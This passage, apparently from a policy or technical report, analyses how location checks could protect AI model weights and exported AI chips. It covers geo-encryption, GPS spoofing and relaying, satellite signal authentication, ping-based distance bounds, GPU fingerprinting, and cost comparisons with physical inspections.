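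The position alone would not work as the key, because there are too few possible positions. Suppose a device measures its latitude and longitude to the nearest centimetre, and an attacker has narrowed each to a one-kilometre range. That leaves 100,000 possible values for each, or 10 billion pairs. An attacker who can test a billion pairs a second could try them all in ten seconds.

Scott and Denning instead combined a random key with a "GeoLock", a number calculated from the place where the recipient should be. The GeoLock can also depend on the time or the recipient's speed. Suppose the random key is 1011 and the GeoLock is 0110. The sender writes a 1 wherever the digits differ and a 0 wherever they match, which gives 1101, and then encrypts this result with the recipient's public key.

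The recipient's device uses its private key to recover 1101, calculates the GeoLock from its own position and repeats the comparison. In the right place, the GeoLock is 0110, and comparing it with 1101 gives back the key, 1011. In another place, the GeoLock might be 0011, which gives 1110, a key that doesn't work. The device never makes a yes-or-no decision that an attacker could remove.

However, an attacker who extracts the private key needs only the approved position to calculate the GeoLock. Scott and Denning were thinking partly of military users, whose positions are secret, but the customer of the example system knows where his server room is. They suggest a function that makes it hard to work out a position from a GeoLock, but the customer would be calculating the GeoLock from the position, which is easy.

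Even an outsider could search for the right place. The Earth's surface has about 5.1 trillion squares with sides of 10 metres, and a computer testing a billion a second would check them all in 85 minutes. Scott and Denning suggest making the calculation slow to prevent this.

The squares also have to suit the receiver's accuracy. If a receiver is accurate to 5 metres and its antenna stands 2 metres from the edge of a square, the receiver will sometimes calculate the GeoLock of the neighbouring square, and an honest customer will get the wrong key. The sender can avoid this by drawing one larger area around the whole site.

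For this scheme to work, the device must keep its private key secret and base the GeoLock on a true measurement. Schneier doubted anyone could guarantee this. He said in CIO Insight's *How Geo-Encryption Makes Copyright Protection Global* that the problem was making the encryption device and the GPS receiver tamperproof. Denning agreed that nobody would ever completely solve the security challenge, but thought the method made attacks much harder.

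#### Films for approved cinemas

The example system resembles Scott and Denning's plan for delivering films, described in *Location Based Encryption & Its Role In Digital Cinema Distribution*. They wanted to send the same encrypted file, of 25 to 190 gigabytes, to cinemas across the United States, with a different location-locked key for each. Studios were spending over a billion dollars a year on copying and distributing films, and satellite transmission would be much cheaper but easy to intercept.

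The studio would put several locks on the key. The distributor's server, the cinema's server and the projector would each remove one, so the key would be useless unless it passed through all three in the right places. Only the projector could use the final key, and it would decrypt the film inside a tamper-resistant case, so the film's protection would depend on sealed hardware as well as location. Each showing would also carry a hidden watermark with its place and time, to help investigators trace pirated copies.

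GeoCodex, the company that Scott and Denning helped to found, made slow progress. It began field trials in 2006, but that December one of its partners told Loose Wire Blog (*Whatever Happened to Geo-encryption?*) that it was still premature to discuss the company publicly. *Geoencryption using Loran* (Qiu, Lo and colleagues, 2007) examined the same idea with Loran, a navigation system whose ground stations sent much stronger signals than satellites do. The United States shut its Loran stations in 2010.

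### False signals

Civil GPS signals follow a published format, and for decades they carried no proof of who sent them. In 2003, Scott and Denning called most civil receivers "trivially easy to spoof", because a receiver connected to a signal simulator calculates whatever position the operator chooses. American military receivers use an encrypted signal, which an enemy can jam but can't generate without the key.

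Experiments have since confirmed how vulnerable the civil signals are. In 2013, a team from the University of Texas at Austin steered a 65-metre yacht off course in the Mediterranean, with its owner's permission. Their equipment sent false signals that first matched the genuine ones and then grew slightly stronger, and no alarm sounded on the bridge. In 2018, Kexiong Zeng and colleagues tested false signals on 40 drivers in a simulator, and 38 followed their navigation to the wrong destination. The cheapest spoofing equipment costs about $200, according to IAPS.

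Those teams' false signals had to compete with genuine ones. A customer who owns the dongle can disconnect the outside antenna and feed false signals through the cable, leaving the receiver no genuine signals to compare them with.

Scott and Denning list several checks that would make this harder. A receiver can look for signals that are unusually strong, or that all come from the same direction instead of from across the sky. It can search for weak genuine signals underneath the strong false ones. It can also look for sudden jumps in position. Finally, it can compare the time in the signals with its own clock, because most simulators of that period couldn't match GPS time exactly.

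These checks would catch simple equipment, but several of them don't suit a dongle. Measuring the direction of a signal takes more than one antenna. Searching for genuine signals is pointless if the customer has blocked them all. Comparing the signals with a clock is more useful, especially against relayed signals, but it needs a good clock.

#### Interference with honest users

Jamming and spoofing are also common enough to affect customers who have done nothing wrong. OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in international aviation, estimated that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and 1,500 a day by August. The International Air Transport Association reported that aircraft lost GPS signals 220% more often in 2024 than in 2021. Most of this interference occurs near conflicts, where armed forces use it against drones and missiles.

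If the example system were in a hospital near such a region, the dongle might calculate that the hospital was at an airport in another country and withhold the key. The provider could allow a grace period, but unless the dongle limited how often it gave one, a dishonest customer could renew it every day by jamming his own receiver.

### Signatures from the satellites

Satellite operators can prevent some spoofing by letting receivers check who sent a signal. In 2003, Scott and Denning reported that American authorities had rejected attempts to add such security to civil GPS, but that Galileo seemed likely to include some.

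Galileo's system is called OSNMA, short for Open Service Navigation Message Authentication. The European Union declared it operational in July 2025, and anyone with a suitable receiver can use it free of charge. It works by publishing each key after the message it protects:

1. The satellite uses a secret key to calculate a short code from its message, and broadcasts both the message and the code.
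2. About 30 seconds later, it broadcasts the key.
3. The receiver uses the key to recalculate the code. If the result matches, only someone who already knew the key could have produced the code.

A forger who waits for the key is too late, because by then receivers no longer accept messages made with it. A forger also can't substitute other keys, because applying a one-way function to each new key gives the previous one, back to a first key that Galileo's operators have signed.

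OSNMA authenticates the content of the message, such as the satellite's position. But a receiver calculates distance from the signal's arrival time, which this authentication doesn't protect, so an attacker could combine genuine messages with false timing.

The American design, Chimera, also covers the timing. It would insert small marks into the rapid pattern that receivers use to measure the delay. The receiver would record the pattern and, once GPS had published the key, check whether the marks were in the right places. The US Air Force launched an experimental satellite, NTS-3, in August 2025 to test Chimera among other things. Ordinary GPS satellites did not broadcast Chimera at that point.

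### Genuine signals from another place

Neither system prevents relaying. If the customer leaves an antenna in the approved place and sends everything it receives to a dongle in another country, the dongle gets genuine signals with valid codes and the right marks, and the only difference is that they arrive late.

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so 1,000 kilometres of fibre delays every signal by 5 milliseconds. On the toy road, the measured delays become 6.5 and 7.5 milliseconds:

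x/300 + b = 6.5

(600 − x)/300 + b = 7.5

Adding them gives 2 + 2b = 14, so b is now 6 milliseconds, and x is still 150. The delay is the same for every signal, so it appears entirely as clock error. The dongle calculates the position of the antenna 1,000 kilometres away, and the only sign of the relay is an extra 5 milliseconds of apparent clock error.

OSNMA doesn't detect this because it only requires the receiver's clock to be accurate to within about 30 seconds, which is 6,000 times as long as a five-millisecond delay. Encrypting military signals doesn't prevent relaying either, because a relay can forward a signal without decrypting it.

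The dongle could detect the delay if it had an accurate clock of its own. A clock that drifts by one part in a million gains or loses up to one microsecond each second. After 5,000 seconds, or about 83 minutes, its possible error reaches 5 milliseconds, and the dongle can no longer distinguish a signal delay of that length from a fast clock.

Better clocks extend this time. A clock that drifts by one part in 100 million could rule out a 5-millisecond delay for almost six days. A drift of one part in ten billion, which requires a small atomic clock, would extend that to about 19 months. But a 10-kilometre relay across a city adds only 50 microseconds, so even the atomic clock could rule it out for only about six days. That may not matter to a government that only wants the model to stay in the country, but it does matter if the provider has approved a single room.

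The clock must also stay independent of the satellites. Receivers normally correct their clocks from the signals, but a dongle that did so would set its clock late by the length of the relay's delay and could no longer detect it. The provider would have to set the clock before shipping the dongle and periodically reset it from a trusted source. A signed time message sent over the internet might take tens of milliseconds to arrive, so the time it gives is too uncertain for detecting a delay of five milliseconds.

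### When the dongle stays behind

The customer can defeat the location check without deceiving the receiver. He can leave the dongle in the approved room and forward its messages to a computer abroad, as he could with an ordinary dongle. The receiver then measures the dongle's position correctly, but the software is running abroad.

Denning and MacDoran's own design allowed something similar, because they suggested that a whole office could share one rooftop antenna and sensor, which would supply the site's location whenever any user connected to an outside system. If an employee abroad connects to the protected system through the office network, that system receives the office's correct location but no information about where the employee is.

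Vedantam's patent application for Flexera addresses part of this problem with a token that uses short-range radio, either Bluetooth, with a typical range of about 10 metres, or Wi-Fi, with a range of 20 to 30 metres. A teacher could carry the token into a classroom, and the software on the students' computers would run until the teacher left. But a pair of radios can extend this range by relaying the signal. Car thieves have long used this method to connect a car to a key inside the owner's house, and it would also work on a token.

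His design also keeps the location sensor out of the token, but then the computer's owner can alter the software that reads it.

Encrypting the model's key for one protected processor stops the customer from using a different processor, but not from moving the approved one. To ensure that the receiver's position is also the processor's, the manufacturer would have to seal both into the same tamper-resistant case. But the antenna cable would still have to leave the case, and the customer could connect a relay to it.

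| Defence | False signals | Relayed genuine signals | Dongle left behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed message (OSNMA) | Stops false messages, but not false timing | No effect | No effect |
| Signed message and timing pattern (Chimera) | Stops most, once in service | No effect | No effect |
| Accurate independent clock | Catches those with the wrong time | Catches delays larger than the clock's possible error | No effect |
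| Receiver and processor in one sealed case | No effect | No effect | Stops it |

A provider would need at least three of these to cover all three attacks, and short relays would still succeed once the clock had drifted far enough. The remaining option, which doesn't use satellites, is to measure how long the processor takes to answer a server at a known place. The response time limits how far the processor can be from that server.

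### Detecting movement instead

The provider could also check the computer's location once, at installation, and then detect whether anyone moves it. Some makers of five-axis milling machines, including DMG Mori, already fit them with relocation detectors. These machines can shape parts for cars or for missiles, so governments license their export for a particular customer and site.

A typical detector senses tilt and vibration, and a battery can keep it working while the machine is unplugged. If it detects a move, the machine's controller will not start until the maker unlocks it, normally after checking the new site. The detector needs no outside signal, so it works in a basement and nobody can spoof it by radio.

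A motion sensor could in theory track how far the machine has moved by adding up every acceleration since installation, but small errors grow quickly. If the sensor constantly reads 0.01 metres per second squared too high, about a thousandth of the Earth's gravity, the calculated position will be wrong by 65 kilometres after an hour. A detector that only registers jolts avoids this problem, but it can't distinguish a move to the next room from a move to another country, and an earthquake might set it off.

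Little public evidence shows how well these detectors work. Makers learn of a move when a customer asks them to unlock a machine, but a customer who disables the detector has no reason to ask. Even complete records of unlocking requests would therefore miss the most serious cases. A diverted machine tool also needs spare parts and service from its maker, which gives some customers a reason to keep to the rules. Someone with a stolen copy of a model doesn't have that reason, because the copy needs no parts or service.

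A group of AI machines could detect when one of them is removed. Mark Tehranipoor, co-founder of the security company Caspia Technologies, describes such a method in Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips*. Neighbouring machines regularly signal each other, so a smuggler would have to move the whole group together. The method reveals less about the customer than GPS tracking does, because it shows that the machines are together but not where they are. It would not work for a customer of the example system who has only one computer.

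IAPS suggests watching for changes in how long a chip takes to respond to a server. If a chip has responded in 12 milliseconds for months and suddenly takes 40, someone may have moved it, or the data centre may have changed its internet connection. IAPS therefore treats the change as a reason to investigate.

### One signal among several

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, considered satellite positioning for tracking exported AI chips and decided against relying on it. Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, explained why in *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026). The team required a method to be verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable, and found that only physical inspections and signal timing currently met all four criteria. GPS-based methods failed on security. Nvidia's location tool also does without a satellite receiver and uses network delays and signed data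 from the chip, according to CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag, Nvidia vẫn tung ra cách*.

IAPS also advises against relying on satellite positioning alone, but sees a use for it with customers who are very worried about being caught, such as an international company under close supervision. If such a company faked its position, a misunderstanding about a licence would become deliberate fraud. The example system's receiver would also work for careless customers, who aren't trying to deceive anyone.

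Satellite positioning is typically accurate to between 3 and 100 metres, according to IAPS, compared with 10 to 1,000 kilometres for timing. Timing might show that a computer is somewhere in western Germany, and the satellite position might then identify the building. A customer lying about the location would have to make the two results agree, and if they didn't, the provider would know which site to inspect.

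That use doesn't require the model to stop when a check fails. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told Semiconductor Engineering that verifying a chip's location adds no real new opening for attackers, but that the power to shut chips down remotely could. The example system's dongle doesn't take remote commands, but anyone who jams its receiver can still stop the model. If the dongle instead reported its position to the provider and left the model running, a hospital with a jammed receiver would have to answer questions but could keep using the model to treat patients. A customer who had moved the computer could also keep using the model until someone came to inspect the site.

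## Can signal timing prove location instead?

A server can calculate a chip's maximum distance by sending it a message and timing the reply, because no signal travels faster than light. Network engineers call such a test message a ping, so policy researchers call the method ping-based location verification. It needs no rooftop antenna and works wherever the chip has a network connection.

El Español's *A la caza del chip de IA* (2026) compares the idea to Apple's Find My, which shows people where they left their phones. But people who lose a phone want Apple to find it, while a smuggler will try to mislead the server.

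### How a reply limits the distance

Suppose a reply arrives T milliseconds after the server sent its message, and the chip spent p milliseconds preparing it. The signal was travelling for the remaining T − p milliseconds and covered the distance d twice, there and back. If its speed was at most v, then

2d ≤ v × (T − p)

d ≤ v × (T − p) / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip's reply arrives after 20 milliseconds and its processing time is negligible, the chip is at most 200 × 20 / 2 = 2,000 kilometres away. In a vacuum, light travels 300 kilometres per millisecond, which raises the limit to 3,000 kilometres.

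Most long-distance internet traffic runs through fibre, so the lower limit is usually right. But radio signals travel through air almost as fast as light in a vacuum, so a determined customer could exceed that limit by building a chain of microwave towers. A check that must work against every customer has to use the higher limit.

The server can subtract processing time only if the chip's minimum processing time is known. Otherwise it has to count the whole delay as travel time, and each millisecond the chip spends processing adds 100 kilometres to the fibre limit. Detours and busy routers also slow the reply, but the server can reduce these effects by sending a hundred pings and keeping the fastest reply.

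### Why a cheat can add delay but not remove it

A customer can delay a reply, but can't make it arrive sooner than the signal can travel. Alpay and Alpay (2026), in *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, therefore call the response time one-sided evidence. A fast reply shows that something nearby answered, but a slow one might come from a distant chip or from a nearby one whose owner added a delay.

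Several servers together can narrow the area. Suppose two servers are 1,000 kilometres apart, and a chip answers the first in 6 milliseconds and the second in 5. If the signals travel at fibre speed, the chip is within 600 kilometres of the first server and within 500 of the second. Circles with those radii overlap in a lens-shaped area about 100 kilometres wide and 456 kilometres long, and the chip must be inside it. If the owner adds 10 milliseconds to both replies, the circles and their overlap grow, but the overlap still includes the chip's true position.

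A server loses this guarantee if it guesses the chip's most likely position instead of setting limits on where the chip could be. On a straight road with servers at kilometre 0 and kilometre 1,000, a chip at kilometre 300 answers in 3 and 7 milliseconds. If its owner delays the first reply by 4 milliseconds, both replies take 7 milliseconds, and the best guess moves to kilometre 500. A server that sets limits concludes only that the chip is between kilometres 300 and 700, which is true.

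Guesses can also make a chip seem closer than it is. Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, warn that smugglers could use fast private cables to disguise a chip's location. Suppose a server assumes that ordinary, indirect traffic covers 100 kilometres per millisecond. If the round trip took 10 milliseconds, the server would place the chip 500 kilometres away, but over a direct cable it could be 1,000 kilometres away.

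A regulator should therefore require proof that a chip is close to an approved place, not just evidence that it seems far from a forbidden one. This means having servers near every approved place.

#### How precise is it in practice?

Alpay and Alpay tested the method on GPUs they rented from cloud providers. For one machine, which the provider said was in Sofia, they timed signals to 30 measurement points around the world. The smallest resulting circle had a radius of 3,168 kilometres. The timing ruled out nine of the 11 false locations they checked, including New York and Mumbai, but would have accepted Reykjavik.

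They got much better results from RIPE Atlas, a network of small measuring devices that volunteers host around the world. With 168 of these devices, they placed an Nvidia B200 within 44 kilometres of the data centre its provider had named. The nearest device received a reply in 0.79 milliseconds, so the GPU could be at most 79 kilometres away from it. For an older V100, that limit was 298 kilometres, and they placed the GPU within 270 kilometres of its stated site. Both tests ruled out all 11 false locations.

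The B200 test originally had one more device, which reported a reply too fast to be possible for its registered location. Alpay and Alpay discarded it because its owner had probably registered it in the wrong place by accident. Avellar and Grunewald point out that an adversary who takes over a landmark server can fake its measurements deliberately. The system's operator needs enough other servers to notice that the fake measurements contradict theirs.

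Some borders require greater precision. The Malaysian city of Johor Bahru is roughly 20 kilometres from central Singapore, and a server can show that a chip is within 20 kilometres only if the reply arrives within 0.2 milliseconds. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* notes that a landmark very close to the chip could measure its position very precisely. It also describes a way to protect the owner's privacy, in which the chip contacts the landmark without identifying itself, measures the delay and then certifies only that it is in an allowed area.

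### Making sure the right device answers

Timing gives the distance to whatever device replied. Brands and Chaum (1994), in *Distance-Bounding Protocols*, addressed the problem of relayed replies when a person identifies himself at the entrance to a building. An accomplice at the door could forward the door's challenge by radio to someone far away with a genuine card, then pass the answer back.

The forwarding adds a delay that is too short to notice easily. Radio waves can travel 150 kilometres and back in one millisecond, and a card might need several milliseconds to calculate a signature. If the calculation time varies by even one millisecond, the door can't detect a detour of that length.

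Brands and Chaum's solution was to time a very simple exchange and leave the slow calculation until afterwards:

1. The card chooses a secret row of random bits and sends the door a sealed version, which it can't change later.
2. The door sends one random bit and times the reply. If the card's next secret bit is 0, the card returns the door's bit unchanged. If it is 1, the card returns the opposite. They repeat this for the whole row.
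3. The card reveals its secret bits and signs a record of the exchange.

An accomplice who waits for the distant card's answer will reply too late. If he replies at once, he has to guess each bit, with an even chance of being right. With 20 bits, he would succeed about once in a million attempts.

According to *Distance-Bounding Proof of Knowledge to Avoid Real-Time Attacks*, the method is feasible under strict conditions: one-bit messages on a dedicated channel, and no calculation during the exchange beyond a simple logical step. An AI chip behind a data centre's routers can't meet those conditions. But a regulator checking which country a chip is in can tolerate an error of a millisecond, so the chip can sign a fresh random number and send it back in an ordinary internet message.

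Both versions fail if the owner copies the secret key and gives it to an accomplice. The accomplice can then use a device next to the door or the landmark server to produce every answer on time.

### Can position be proved without a secret?

It would be safer for the servers to recognise a device purely by its location, without having to trust a key. Chandran, Goyal and colleagues (2009) proved in *Position Based Cryptography* that this is impossible if several cheats work together and can intercept and store unlimited amounts of data.

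A toy example shows the attack. Two servers stand at kilometre 0 and kilometre 600 of a straight road, and a device claims to be at kilometre 300. Each server sends the device a number by radio at the same moment, and the device has to multiply the two numbers and return the result to both servers. The radio signals travel at 300 kilometres per millisecond, so the numbers reach kilometre 300 after 1 millisecond and both servers expect an answer after 2.

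A single cheat at kilometre 200 would fail. The far server's number reaches him after 1.33 milliseconds. He can still answer the near server on time, but his answer reaches the far server after 2.67 milliseconds, which is too late.

Two cheats, at kilometres 200 and 400, can defeat this check. At 0.67 milliseconds, each receives the number from the nearer server, keeps a copy and sends one to the other cheat. At 1.33 milliseconds, both have both numbers. Each multiplies them and sends the product to the nearer server, and both products arrive at exactly 2 milliseconds. The check wrongly places a device at kilometre 300.

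More servers or a harder calculation wouldn't help, because the cheaters can surround the claimed position and do everything an honest device could do. ERCIM News' *Position Based Quantum Cryptography* describes a setting where opponents control all the space that honest participants don't occupy. A chip smuggler could manage with less control by renting a computer near each landmark server.

*The Garden-Hose Game* (2011) traces the result to the cheats' ability to store what they receive and share it at the same time. Chandran and colleagues got around this by assuming a limit on how much data the cheats can intercept. The servers then send more than that, so the cheats can't forward all of it. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography* (2010) describes this assumption as relatively hard to justify in practice.

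Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so researchers hoped that servers could send quantum signals instead. *Position-Based Quantum Cryptography and the Garden-Hose Game* (2012) dates the first such schemes to 2002, when the physicist Adrian Kent studied them as "quantum tagging". Later work showed that no quantum scheme is secure against colluders with unlimited resources. But to break one, colluders must share pairs of entangled particles in advance, and the paper studies how many pairs they need.

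Signed pings avoid the 2009 result only because the chip has a secret key. Cheaters without the key can't produce the right signature from any location, but cheaters who have it can place a copy of the key next to every landmark while the real chip is somewhere else. The location claim is therefore only as good as the protection of the key. *Secure Positioning of Mobile Terminals with Simplex Radio Communication* reaches the same conclusion for radio devices, where colluding terminals can be stopped only if the keys and random challenges stay secret.

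The TEE.fail researchers extracted such keys from Intel and AMD processors with less than $1,000 of equipment. Tee and Happel (2026) warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that keys in Nvidia's GPUs may also be vulnerable, although the tools they mention, focused ion beams and laser scanning microscopes, are specialist laboratory equipment.

### Recognising a GPU by its irregularities

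Tee and Happel propose identifying each GPU by small manufacturing differences, so that there is no key to steal. They tested a program that makes the GPU's many processing units race to read a shared counter and add one to it. The first unit to arrive reads 0, the next reads 1, and so on. The order varies from one GPU to another, even within the same model, so the list of readings works as a fingerprint.

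A customer could record a fixed fingerprint and replay it after moving the chip. To prevent this, the program takes a starting number, or seed, that affects which parts of each unit it uses and how long they wait. A different seed gives a different fingerprint. The manufacturer would run the program with many secret seeds before selling the chip and keep the results. Each location check would then use a new seed.

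The test consisted of 480 runs on 24 rented Nvidia H200 GPUs, with two seeds per GPU and ten runs per seed. Tee and Happel treated eight of every ten runs as the manufacturer's records and tried to match the other two. A single run identified the right GPU 98.8% of the time. When they took the better match from a pair of runs, they were right every time, although given the statistical uncertainty, the true rate could be as low as 98.5%.

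Matching one GPU among 24 is much easier than matching one among the hundreds of thousands that a company might export. Tee and Happel expect larger numbers of GPUs to require more fingerprints per chip. They have not established whether a GPU's fingerprint changes with temperature or age, or after transport. Recording enough fingerprints for a daily check over five years would also take the manufacturer nearly 12 hours per chip, because the checks would use about 1,825 seeds, each requiring eight runs of 2.9 seconds.

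#### The conflict with timing

The 2.9-second running time causes a more serious problem. A location check has to subtract the running time from the response time, and a 1% difference in the running time is 29 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to travel through 2,900 kilometres of fibre and back. If the running time naturally varied by that much, or if the owner raised the GPU's clock speed to make it 1% faster, he could move the GPU from Singapore to southern China and still answer on time. To place a chip to within 100 kilometres, the server would have to know the running time to within one millisecond, or about 0.03%.

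Tee and Happel recognise that the running time must be consistent and that the owner must not be able to shorten it. Their experiment measured how well the fingerprints identify GPUs but did not test either requirement. An owner could also defeat the method by simulating his GPU well enough to calculate its fingerprints on another machine. Tee and Happel suggest developing many different fingerprint programs, so that an owner who had learned to imitate one could still face an unfamiliar one at the next check.

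Measuring the distance with a quick ping and checking the identity separately with a slow fingerprint would not prove where the GPU is. The owner could leave a small computer in the approved country to answer the pings and forward each fingerprint request to the GPU abroad. The forwarding would add perhaps 30 milliseconds to a reply that already takes three seconds.

Alpay and Alpay combine a fingerprint with network timing in a similar way, and argue that the fingerprint stops such relays. Their certificate joins the two records with a cryptographic hash, which prevents anyone from altering either of them later. But it doesn't show that the GPU was in the machine that answered the network signals. Their fingerprint drifted by only a tiny fraction of a percent during six hours of heavy use. They tested whether it could distinguish two different GPU models, but rely on earlier research for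 distinguishing GPUs of the same model.

### Is timing better than sending an inspector?

An imperfect method is good enough for a regulator if it catches more smugglers for the same money. Tavenner reports that in October 2026 CSET published a comparison of five categories of method: physical inspections, chips sent in by post, video inspections, inventory software, and geolocation, which includes satellite positioning, pings, and estimates from the networks a chip connects to. Only physical inspections and pings met all four of CSET's criteria.

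CSET then simulated more than 10 million scenarios to compare physical inspections with pings, modelling what each method would cost and how many diverted chips it would detect. Physical inspections did not detect more diverted chips per dollar than pings in any scenario.

That result is strong, but it depends on the model's assumptions and on the choice of measure. In an invented example, pings cost $1 million and find 100 smuggled chips, while inspections cost $20 million and find 500. Pings cost less per chip found ($10,000 versus $40,000), but pings alone would miss at least 400 chips. CSET concludes that the most effective approach would probably combine pings with a small number of physical inspections.

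Jacob Feldgoise, one of the researchers, told Tavenner that pings have serious limitations. He expects location checks to produce leads for investigators and make smuggling more expensive, but thinks nobody can know how much smuggling the extra cost would deter. The scale of smuggling is also uncertain, because investigators know only about the cases they have found. One estimate is that over 450,000 advanced chips were smuggled to China in 2024 and 2025.

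Avellar and Grunewald's paper, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) first published in August 2026, reaches similar conclusions about pings. But it rates one alternative higher than CSET does. In that alternative, the regulator picks chips at random and asks their owners to send them in.

| Method | Effectiveness, according to Avellar and Grunewald | Meets CSET's four criteria? |
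|---|---|---|
| Physical inspection | High | Yes |
| Timing of pings | High | Yes |
| Chips sent in by their owners | High | No |
| Video inspection | Medium | No |

Inspectors can be fooled too. Avellar and Grunewald describe a 2026 indictment in which American prosecutors accused three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of smuggling servers to China. According to the indictment, the group showed inspectors non-working copies with the original serial numbers, and one of the men posed as an assistant from a local law firm. A non-working copy can't sign a random number, so an inspector with a laptop and a list of the chips' public keys would have spotted the copies.

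#### What it would cost and how soon it could work

Avellar and Grunewald estimate that the firmware would cost less than $1 million to develop and the landmark servers between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year. In 2024, IAPS had expected the whole system to cost less than $1 million over several years. Even the higher estimate is small compared with the price of the chips. According to charges described by El Español, one man arrested in October 2026 sold servers worth more than $300 million.

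Estimates of how soon a system could be ready also vary. Avellar and Grunewald list pings among the methods that could be in place in about a year. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates two to four years. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers software-based timing feasible in the near term but says hardware with strong tamper resistance still needs research. A system launched early will therefore rely on keys that a well-equipped owner may be able to extract.

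### Nvidia's own location software

Nvidia's location tool measures how long a chip takes to communicate with Nvidia's servers. TechInformed, citing Reuters, reports that customers would install it themselves as part of an optional service. *Nvidia Develops Location Verification Tech for AI Chips* adds that the service was built for companies that want to monitor the performance and condition of large GPU fleets, and that Nvidia planned to offer it first on its Blackwell chips.

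The software uses the same physical principle as the IAPS proposal, but it is meant for owners who want to track their own chips. A company with 50,000 GPUs in six countries has no reason to falsify their locations, whereas a smuggler wouldn't install the software. An Nvidia official compared its accuracy to that of other internet-based location services. Those services usually estimate the most likely position, so the software may also be open to the kind of deception that a strict distance limit prevents.

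Under Avellar and Grunewald's plan, by contrast, the manufacturer would add the feature to the chip's firmware. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US agency that enforces export controls, could ask owners to run a check and would keep a register of where each chip should be. Nvidia's software could supply much of the technology, but somebody would still have to require owners to use it and investigate those who didn't.

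### When a chip doesn't answer

A chip can reply to a ping only when it has power and a network connection. Avellar and Grunewald point out that pings therefore give little information during shipping and storage, when a buyer can easily divert the chips. *Where Are the Chips Now?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 Nvidia H200s were in storage in Hong Kong, awaiting shipment to mainland China. Landmark servers could not have located those chips while they were in storage.

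| What has happened to the chip | What the server receives |
|---|---|
| It is running at the approved site | A fast, signed reply |
| It is running elsewhere and still connected | A signed reply that is too slow |
| It is running elsewhere and the owner has blocked the check | Nothing |
| It is in a warehouse or on a ship | Nothing |
| It has broken down | Nothing |

The server can't distinguish the last three cases, but the number of silent chips gives a clue. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 GPUs at an American supercomputing centre, which replaced about 0.45% of them a year because of faults. At that rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would replace about 45 a year, or roughly four a month. If 500 went silent in one week, the cause might be a broken cable, but a regulator would have good reason to ask why.

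The regulator could also require every exported chip to report from its destination within 60 days. A diverted shipment would stand out when it missed the deadline, but by then the smugglers might have sold it several times. The deadline would also flag honest buyers whose data centres opened late.

Asking owners to send in randomly chosen chips is one way to check hardware that is switched off. Avellar and Grunewald suggest giving owners 24 to 48 hours to send each chip to the nearest US embassy or trade office. That is long enough to fly a single chip back from a neighbouring country, but a smuggler who had moved thousands could not know which ones to keep nearby.

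Under all these methods, a chip's failure to respond is a reason to investigate. The Chip Security Act, a US bill that would require location checks on exported AI chips, follows the same approach, so a chip that never responded would keep working. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, a defence of the bill, quotes a clause that says the bill may not be read as requiring a kill switch or other mechanism that could hinder a chip's operation.

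### Giving keys only to chips in approved places

A software provider can treat silence more strictly, because it doesn't have to disable anything. It can simply keep the decryption key until the chip has shown where it is. For the example system, the provider would add a distance check to the key release described earlier:

1. The provider sets up a landmark server about 100 kilometres from the customer's site.
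2. The customer starts the protected virtual machine, and the hardware signs evidence of its identity and software.
3. The landmark sends a fresh random number, and the protected processor signs it and sends it back.
4. If the reply arrives within 3 milliseconds, the processor is at most 300 kilometres away by fibre, or 450 at the speed of light in a vacuum.
5. The key server confirms that the processor that answered is the one that will receive the key, then sends the key in a form that only this processor can read.
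6. The software repeats the check every hour and erases the weights from memory if it fails.

The device that answers the ping also runs the model, so the customer can no longer leave a dongle in the approved room and run the model elsewhere. But the provider has to check the GPU as well as the main processor, because the TEE.fail researchers passed off another computer's GPU attestation as their own.

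Even an honest customer would need a working internet connection to keep using the model. If a digger cut the hospital's cable, the model would stop within the hour. A grace period would have the same drawback as it does with expiring licences.

A site with no outside connection can't use a distant landmark. The provider could put a sealed landmark device in the building, and *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* suggests that a landmark could be a tamper-resistant AI device. But a customer who moved both machines together would pass every check, so the landmark would need its own way of detecting a move.

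#### Users in another country

The check locates the processor but not its users. A user abroad can send a prompt to a model in the approved building and read the answer without changing the chip's response to the landmark. Tech Policy Press' *Why Tracking the Location of AI Chips Is a Mirage* makes this objection to chip tracking in general. A GPU in Singapore could be serving an American company's regional customers or belong to an intermediary with ties to China.

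Remote use is already common. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented cloud access supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power. The US government has started to control remote use separately. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence for advanced chips going to data centres that provide more than a set amount of remote computing to companies headquartered in China or certain other countries.

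The provider of the example system could require each user to log in and could ping the user's computer to estimate its distance. But a user in another country could control a computer in the approved building through a remote desktop, and the provider would measure the distance to that computer instead of the user's own. Only the customer's staff and records could show who was controlling it.

#### Weights that have already escaped

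Location checks also have no effect on weights that a customer has already saved as plaintext. He can run them on any suitable hardware, including older GPUs and Chinese chips that have no location feature. The provider's server would record only that he had stopped requesting the key, which would also happen if he switched the model off.

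## What changes if the software stays on the provider's servers?

The main alternative to shipping protected software is hosted access. The customer sends a prompt over the internet, the model runs in the provider's data centre, and only the answer comes back. Because the provider never ships the weights, it has nothing to protect on the customer's premises.

Hosting would make most of the example system unnecessary. The customer couldn't extract the model's key, copy the weights from memory or carry them abroad, because neither the key nor the weights would be on his computer. An attacker would have to break into the provider's servers or recruit an insider. A state might manage that, but the provider would only have to defend its own sites instead of a hundred customers' server rooms.

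The customer may still need a small hardware device, but only to prove their identity. A thief who takes the device apart gains at most a login, which the provider can cancel.

### Logging in with a security key

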